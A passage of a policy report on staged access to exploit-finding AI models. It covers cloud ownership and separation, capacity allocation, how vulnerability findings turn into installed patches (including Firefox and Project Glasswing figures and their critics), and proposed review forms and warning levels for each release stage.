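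The argument also applies to staged releases. Suppose two water companies get a model on the same day, at the same price, and it wrongly reports a flaw in the controller they both use. Although the companies were treated equally, engineers at both may shut down a working pump to look for the flaw. A regulator would still need to test the model's accuracy, whoever owned the data centre.

### Effects on security

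None of the separation proposals includes a measurement of its effect on the security of dangerous models, so what follows is inference. Separation could lead to more companies holding copies of a model's weights. If each company had an independent 1% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 1% with one company and about 3% with three.

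Separation would affect developers differently. Anthropic already runs Claude on other companies' computers, so stopping Amazon from making models would not by itself add another company with a copy of Claude. Google both develops Gemini and owns the data centres that can run it. If a law split those businesses, the model developer would need an outside host or new data centres, and either would create another place to secure. Rules that encouraged developers to use several clouds would also increase the number of copies of each model.

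Separating infrastructure owners from access sellers might slow the response to an attack. If the cloud company sees unusual traffic and the developer sees suspicious prompts, neither may have enough evidence alone to suspend an account. An integrated company can combine this evidence more easily if its departments cooperate. But existing partnerships already divide these duties, as Anthropic's difficulties with reviewing alerts on Bedrock show. A contract that specifies who must act, and within how many hours, would help under any form of ownership.

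A separated host would have less reason to exaggerate flaws in one model or overlook them in another, so officials could trust its warnings more. However, it might issue fewer warnings, because a company that only rents out computers has less need for staff who can test advanced models. Amazon's researchers may have been able to examine Fable partly because Amazon develops models itself.

### One release under three arrangements

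A hypothetical release shows how much difference ownership makes. A developer has a model that writes exploits and runs it in a cloud company's data centres. On 1 March, the developer gives access to 20 software makers, including the cloud company, which has to repair its own systems. It adds 300 utilities and security firms on 1 June and releases a filtered version to the public on 1 December. In the first two arrangements, the cloud company also sells a competing model.

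| | Integrated owner | Integrated owner with nondiscrimination rules | Separated owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom can it delay? | The developer's customers, by giving its own model the scarce processors | The same customers, but only through poor service that is hard to prove | Any customer, for example to serve one that pays more |
| What can it observe? | The developer's customers and their usage, which its product staff may exploit | The same information, unless the rules also keep it from product staff | The same information, but it has no competing model to promote |
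| Whom can it exclude? | A rival developer, or a customer it does not want | Nobody the developer has approved, unless a published security rule applies | Anyone, unless the law also requires equal access |
| What can it gain from March to June? | A lead for its own products | A smaller lead, if its rivals get access on the same day | Safer data centres, but no lead for a model |

These differences matter in the June stage, when the 300 new organisations each need ten processors, or 3,000 in total. The cloud company has 5,000 free, but its own model could use 4,000 of them.

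An integrated owner that serves itself first leaves 1,000 processors for the developer, enough for 100 organisations. The other 200 have permission to use the model but can't run it. Under a nondiscrimination rule that shares any shortage in proportion to demand, each side gets five-sevenths of what it asked for, and about 214 organisations can start. A separated owner has no model of its own to favour, but without an equal-access rule it could sell 4,000 processors to a film studio that offered a higher price, and again only 100 organisations would start.

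Separation therefore removes one motive for delay but does not guarantee anyone capacity. Even with equal treatment, 86 organisations would wait while the competing model uses processors for ordinary work. For a security release, reserving capacity for approved defenders would be better. All 300 could then start in June, and the cloud company would still have 2,000 processors for other uses.

By December the danger is mainly commercial. An integrated owner could launch its own security product on the same day and give it a better place in its marketplace. A nondiscrimination rule could forbid that, and a separated owner would have no such product. Under all three arrangements, including separation, the developer still writes the admission rules and can favour its largest customers.

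### Lighter remedies

A developer can address much of this through contracts before anyone changes who owns a data centre. It could give early access only to the cloud company's security staff and forbid them to share results with the people who build and sell models. European energy law places a similar restriction on network operators. Separate accounts and logs would let an auditor check who used the model, but would not reveal private conversations between colleagues.

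Equal access dates are easier to check. If the cloud company's product staff get access on 1 March, competing cloud companies that meet the same security requirements should get it that day too. If the developer thinks that would admit too many people, it can make every product team wait until 1 June. The same rule should apply to companies in which the developer or the cloud company has invested.

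The developer should also reserve the capacity for each stage before announcing its date. The contract could require the cloud company to publish how much capacity it delivered, and let the developer move to a second host if the company delivered less than it promised. The second host would have to pass the developer's security checks in advance, so that the developer wouldn't have to copy dangerous weights to an unfamiliar company in an emergency.

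A company that reports a flaw in a rival's model should declare its shares, contracts and competing products. An independent tester could then try to reproduce the result before officials acted on it, except when waiting would put people in immediate danger. In June 2026, such a test might have shown whether Amazon's researchers had found something serious, regardless of Amazon's reasons for looking.

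These remedies are weaker than separation because the owner keeps its motive to cheat. But they are faster and easier to reverse, and they avoid the costs that electricity companies faced when governments broke them up. They are the better choice while the evidence of harm in staged releases is mostly incentives and warnings. Repeated breaches would give a regulator good reason to stop the owner from selling models at all, especially if the owner had given a rival's access class too little capacity or passed details of the rival's customers to its own sales team.

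## Judging whether a stage has worked

If a developer announces at the end of a window that its early users found 1,000 flaws, nobody outside can tell from this number whether anyone is safer, because a flaw stays dangerous until somebody writes a fix and the people at risk install it. An admission authority deciding whether to open the next stage needs to follow the work from the admission of early users to the installation of fixes on the systems that attackers would have reached.

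### From admission to reduced harm

| Link | What to measure | What a good number can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Organisations admitted, by type, and how many people depend on each | Most of them may already have had good security |
| Use | Share that ran the model on their own systems in the past month | One trial scan can count as use |
| Valid finding | Share of findings that an outsider reproduced, and how severe the software's owner thinks they are | The outsider may have checked only the most promising ones |
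| Patch | Share of valid flaws with a shipped repair, and the days from report to repair | Programmers may have done the easy repairs first |
| Installation | Share of affected machines running the repaired version | The oldest machines may all be in hospitals |
| Reduced harm | Break-ins and losses, compared with similar organisations that had no access | Many break-ins go unnoticed |

The authority should follow the same group of flaws from one step to the next. If it divides this month's repairs by this month's findings, a programme that finds flaws quickly will look like a failure only because the newest flaws have not yet reached a programmer.

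### How 1,000 findings become 60 installed repairs

Suppose the fifteen manufacturers in the invented controller example get these results from their window, which runs from 1 March to 1 June.

| | Number | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Findings the model produced | 1,000 | |
| Findings that engineers had time to check | 500 | 50% |
| Real flaws | 450 | 90% |
| Real flaws after removing duplicates | 400 | 89% |
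| Flaws with a shipped patch by 1 June | 160 | 40% |
| Patches that four-fifths of operators had installed by 1 December | 60 | 38% |

The developer could truthfully advertise 1,000 findings or 90% accuracy, although operators have widely installed only 60 repairs.

The table also helps the developer decide where to spend money. Running the model for longer would only lengthen a queue that engineers already can't clear. Checking the other 500 findings might turn up worse flaws to repair first, but if the manufacturers can write only 160 patches in three months, the total would stay at 160. Helping operators install the remaining 100 patches could raise the final figure from 60 to 160.

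Those 100 patches also create a risk, because attackers can work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes, as in *The Oracle's Gambit*. An operator that doesn't install a patch may therefore be in more danger after the patch comes out than before.

### Firefox

Mozilla's work on the Firefox browser is the most complete public example of this chain. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had discovered 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. In April, Firefox 150 included the 271 repairs that Mozilla made with an early version of Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes Mozilla's announcement.

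These are better evidence than a developer's count of findings, because Mozilla owns the code, decides what counts as a flaw and ships the repairs itself. Firefox also normally updates itself, so installing repairs is less of an obstacle than for a pump controller. But the increase from 22 to 271 may not be due only to the newer model being better, since the two searches may also have differed in length and in how much of the browser they covered.

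Mozilla added that it had seen no bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The model therefore mostly made the search faster. A well-funded attacker might also have found some of the 271 bugs without AI, so they were worth fixing whether or not the restriction on Mythos delayed any attackers.

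### Project Glasswing's published results

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* linked Microsoft's forecast of larger patch releases to the company's use of the model.

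Outsiders can check very little of this. *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by the German AI news site KIberblick, points out that partners fix their own software quietly and that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. Anthropic does most of that work itself by scanning open-source projects and reporting flaws to their maintainers. The best public figures therefore describe what Anthropic did with several Claude models, and are little evidence of whether giving partners early access worked.

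Anthropic (2026) publishes the open-source figures on a dashboard. When the company launched it, Coopersmith (2026) recorded most of the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source work | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
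| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

Repairs grew faster than reports, which is encouraging, but about seven in eight reported flaws still had no known patch in November. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic had recently stopped counting many duplicates. The company also warns that users may not have installed the patches widely, so the dashboard provides no evidence about the last two steps in the chain.

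### What independent checks found

The harshest review since September is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes, 15 of them added since 8 September.

KIberblick explains why there are two counts of fixed flaws, 217 and 629. The lower count covers entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The higher count includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, even if they never replied to the report. The higher count is the better measure of protection, because a repair protects users either way. However, both counts come from Anthropic's own records.

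VulnCheck independently counted 442 CVEs (standard public identifiers for software flaws) that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of the flaws. VulnCheck takes the low rate of exploitation as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But maintainers might equally have repaired the flaws in time, or attackers might have used some without anyone noticing.

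Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, and puts flaws that others already knew about in a different category. By that definition, the rise in duplicates from two in September to 1,670 in November shows that Anthropic had been counting some of its findings twice. VulnCheck also misreads this rise, taking it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

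The criticism of Anthropic's accuracy figure is stronger. Outside security firms reviewed only 6,376 findings, about 17% of the total, and Anthropic reports that 94.2% of those were real. Anthropic prioritises the most serious findings, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. Nearly two-thirds of the reports that maintainers received had not gone through this outside review.

Some maintainers have had a much worse experience than average. Of 34 published reports about curl, a common tool for transferring data, its maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. The other nine were still waiting for assessment. Curl is heavily examined and can't represent all 680 projects, but rejecting a false report takes a skilled person's time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026),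 Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything.

Severity ratings need checking too. In May, outside firms assessed 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real but agreed with the severity rating in only 62.4% of cases, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*.

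### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run jointly with private companies. It is meant to receive flaws that people find with AI, verify and rank them, and pass them to government and critical-infrastructure defenders. This could ease the shortage of people to check findings and stop several companies from reporting the same flaw to one volunteer.

Commey notes that intake and ranking had begun by the time of the announcement, but the White House gave no figures on repair times or harm prevented. Gold Eagle is therefore evidence that the government has set up a channel, but not yet that the channel protects anyone. Useful results would include the median time from receiving a flaw to shipping a patch, and the share of affected operators that had installed the patch 30 days after its release.

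### Why access alone does not create defensive capacity

In *Beyond Glasswing*, a Lawfare article, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown. Both give people time, which is wasted unless they use it to produce and distribute a remedy. They think AI has so far made finding software flaws much easier than repairing them. A programmer still has to test each patch, and a rushed patch can do serious damage. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports.

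They want governments to organise three kinds of work during the window. Triage means deciding which defenders to help first, such as energy and water operators and the makers of software used across many sectors. Translation means turning a general model into a tool that works inside a particular hospital or utility, and testing it first on a replica of the real systems. Distribution means getting the tool to people who can run it, if necessary by sending engineers to work alongside them.

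This matters most for what *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls "trailing-edge organizations", firms that rely on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. In a British government survey the paper cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. Such firms have often escaped attack because skilled criminals were scarce and had better targets, but they could become worth attacking if AI makes each attack cheaper.

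Old systems can also delay a repair that is simple to write. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Well-run websites updated quickly, but owners of industrial control systems had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its own software. Some never got a repair because the manufacturer had gone out of business.

Murphy and Stone don't think that writing patches is the main obstacle for most systems, since many attacks succeed long after a patch exists. The Glasswing figures seem to contradict this, because maintainers had not patched most of the flaws reported to them. The difference may come from who maintains the software. Murphy and Stone's evidence includes the fast repairs that Google's Project Zero obtained under its deadlines, while many of Anthropic's reports go to volunteers. An authority should therefore find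 out which step is slowest for each kind of software before it chooses a remedy.

### Money, patching help and shared services

Money helps only if it pays to relieve the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for securing open-source software. Credits can pay for scans and draft patches, but a maintainer with 50 unread reports may need a paid colleague more. Anthropic's earlier $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations can pay for people.

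Efforts to help maintainers patch flaws could start with sending them fewer, better reports. KIberblick runs a small AI scanning service that checks every finding before a maintainer sees it. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 projects. These are its own figures, and the number of reports was easy to manage, but they suggest that a maintainer is more likely to act on eight verified reports than on a hundred doubtful ones. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is spending more than $40 million on tools for hospitals that find and patch flaws automatically, and one team is building replicas of hospital systems for testing.

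Shared services suit organisations that could not run a model even if it were free. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* recommends grants, training, technical assistance, and defensive services that the government provides directly. A public team could scan 200 small water companies, tell each one which three patches to install first, and send an engineer to those that can't install them themselves. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, giving security companies a reason to build products for customers they usually ignore.

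### A review form based on what nobody has measured

Commey lists six still-unmeasured quantities that his model of release decisions requires. An admission authority could put them on a form and fill it in before each stage opens or closes.

| Unmeasured quantity | Question on the form | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Time sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute | How soon could a serious attacker do this without the staged model? | Monthly tests of open models on the same task, and reports of theft or resale |
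| Time and cost for different defenders to get a substitute and use it legally | What are organisations outside the first class using, and what does it cost them? | A survey of waiting and refused applicants, including small ones |
| Time from access to working protection | How long did the fastest quarter, the middle and the slowest quarter take? | Dated records of access, patches and installation |
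| Number of attackers who depend on easy public release, and the harm they would do | Who would gain the capability only when the public does? | Blocked requests and banned accounts on the public version, and police reports |
| Extra protection from admitting more defenders, and the relative cost of attack and defence | What did the newest users repair that earlier users had missed? | Repairs by date of admission, and the cost of a tested patch compared with a working exploit |
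| How often safeguards block legitimate defence, how long an override takes, and whether sensitive evidence can stay with the defender | Could a hospital use the model during an attack? | Timed drills with realistic evidence |

The developer holds some of these records, but it should not survey the applicants it refused or test its competitors' models. The authority should pay someone else to do both. It should also accept "unknown" as an answer, as long as the form lists who will find out and by when. Commey warns that without records kept from the start, nobody can tell a real head start from privileged access that never protected anyone.

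### Signs of failure and possible responses

The authority should choose its warning levels before the stage begins, because once it is under way, everyone involved will have a reason to explain away bad results. The levels below are examples.

| Sign | Example of a warning level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unused places | A third of admitted organisations have not run a scan after 30 days | Widen: offer help, then give the places to others |
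| Patch backlog | Unrepaired serious flaws have grown for two months in a row | Narrow new scans to the most serious flaws and pay for repairs; extend once if patches are already in testing |
| A substitute appears early | An open model completes the restricted task in one of ten attempts | Widen to all waiting defenders at once, and release to the public unless the restriction still prevents serious casual misuse |
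| A leak | An unapproved person uses the model or obtains a list of flaws | Stop the affected accounts, or the whole stage if the source is unknown, and hurry out the exposed repairs |
| A waiting list of mostly small bodies | More than half of those waiting have no security staff | Widen through security firms and public services that can act for them |
| Extensions without evidence | Someone requests a second delay with no new repair data | Refuse, and release on the published date |

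A backlog is the hardest sign to act on, because more time can either let programmers finish their repairs or reward slow work. The authority can find out which by asking what the programmers are doing. Another month could protect many people if 80 patches are in testing, but another month of scanning will lengthen the queue if nobody has opened the reports. Some open-source maintainers have already asked Anthropic to slow its reports so they have time to write patches. In June, Garrity, the researcher who keeps VulnCheck's count, identified ten undisclosed findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day disclosure window.

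A leak doesn't always justify ending the stage. If one contractor shared a password, closing that account solves the problem, while cutting off everyone would also interrupt the defenders' repairs. If somebody has copied the model's weights, closing accounts won't stop the thief, and defenders who don't yet have access need it quickly.

### Why a fall in attacks would prove little

Suppose water companies reported 40 break-ins in the six months before a six-month window and 25 during it. The number might have fallen because the police arrested a gang or attackers moved on to hospitals. If the window began just after an unusually bad period, the number would probably have fallen anyway. A rise to 50 would be equally hard to interpret, because companies with a better model may notice break-ins they used to miss, and because break-ins might have risen to 80 if criminals had received the model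 on the same day as the companies.

A better study would compare similar organisations over the same months. Suppose 300 water and power companies qualify but the developer can support only 150 at first. The developer could draw lots, admit half in June and the rest in September, and have an outside team measure both groups in the same way. Companies whose failure would endanger many people should get access immediately and stay out of the draw.

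Break-ins would be too rare for even this study to detect much of a difference between the groups. If 2% of companies suffer one in three months, the later group would have about three. Halving the risk would lower that to one or two in the earlier group, and chance could easily explain the difference. The share of urgent repairs that each group had installed by September would be more informative.

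The lottery would also not measure the benefit of the manufacturers' patches, since both groups receive them. To measure that benefit, the developer could choose at random which controllers the manufacturers scan first, and compare how quickly those controllers and the rest become safe.

Neither comparison would show whether keeping the model from attackers made a difference. To find out, independent testers could search the old, unpatched software with the best model attackers could have used during the window. If that model finds 150 of the 160 repaired flaws, the restriction gave manufacturers little extra time, although the repairs were still worth making. If it finds only ten, attackers relying on it would probably have missed most of the flaws, and the window gave manufacturers time they would not have had with an immediate release.
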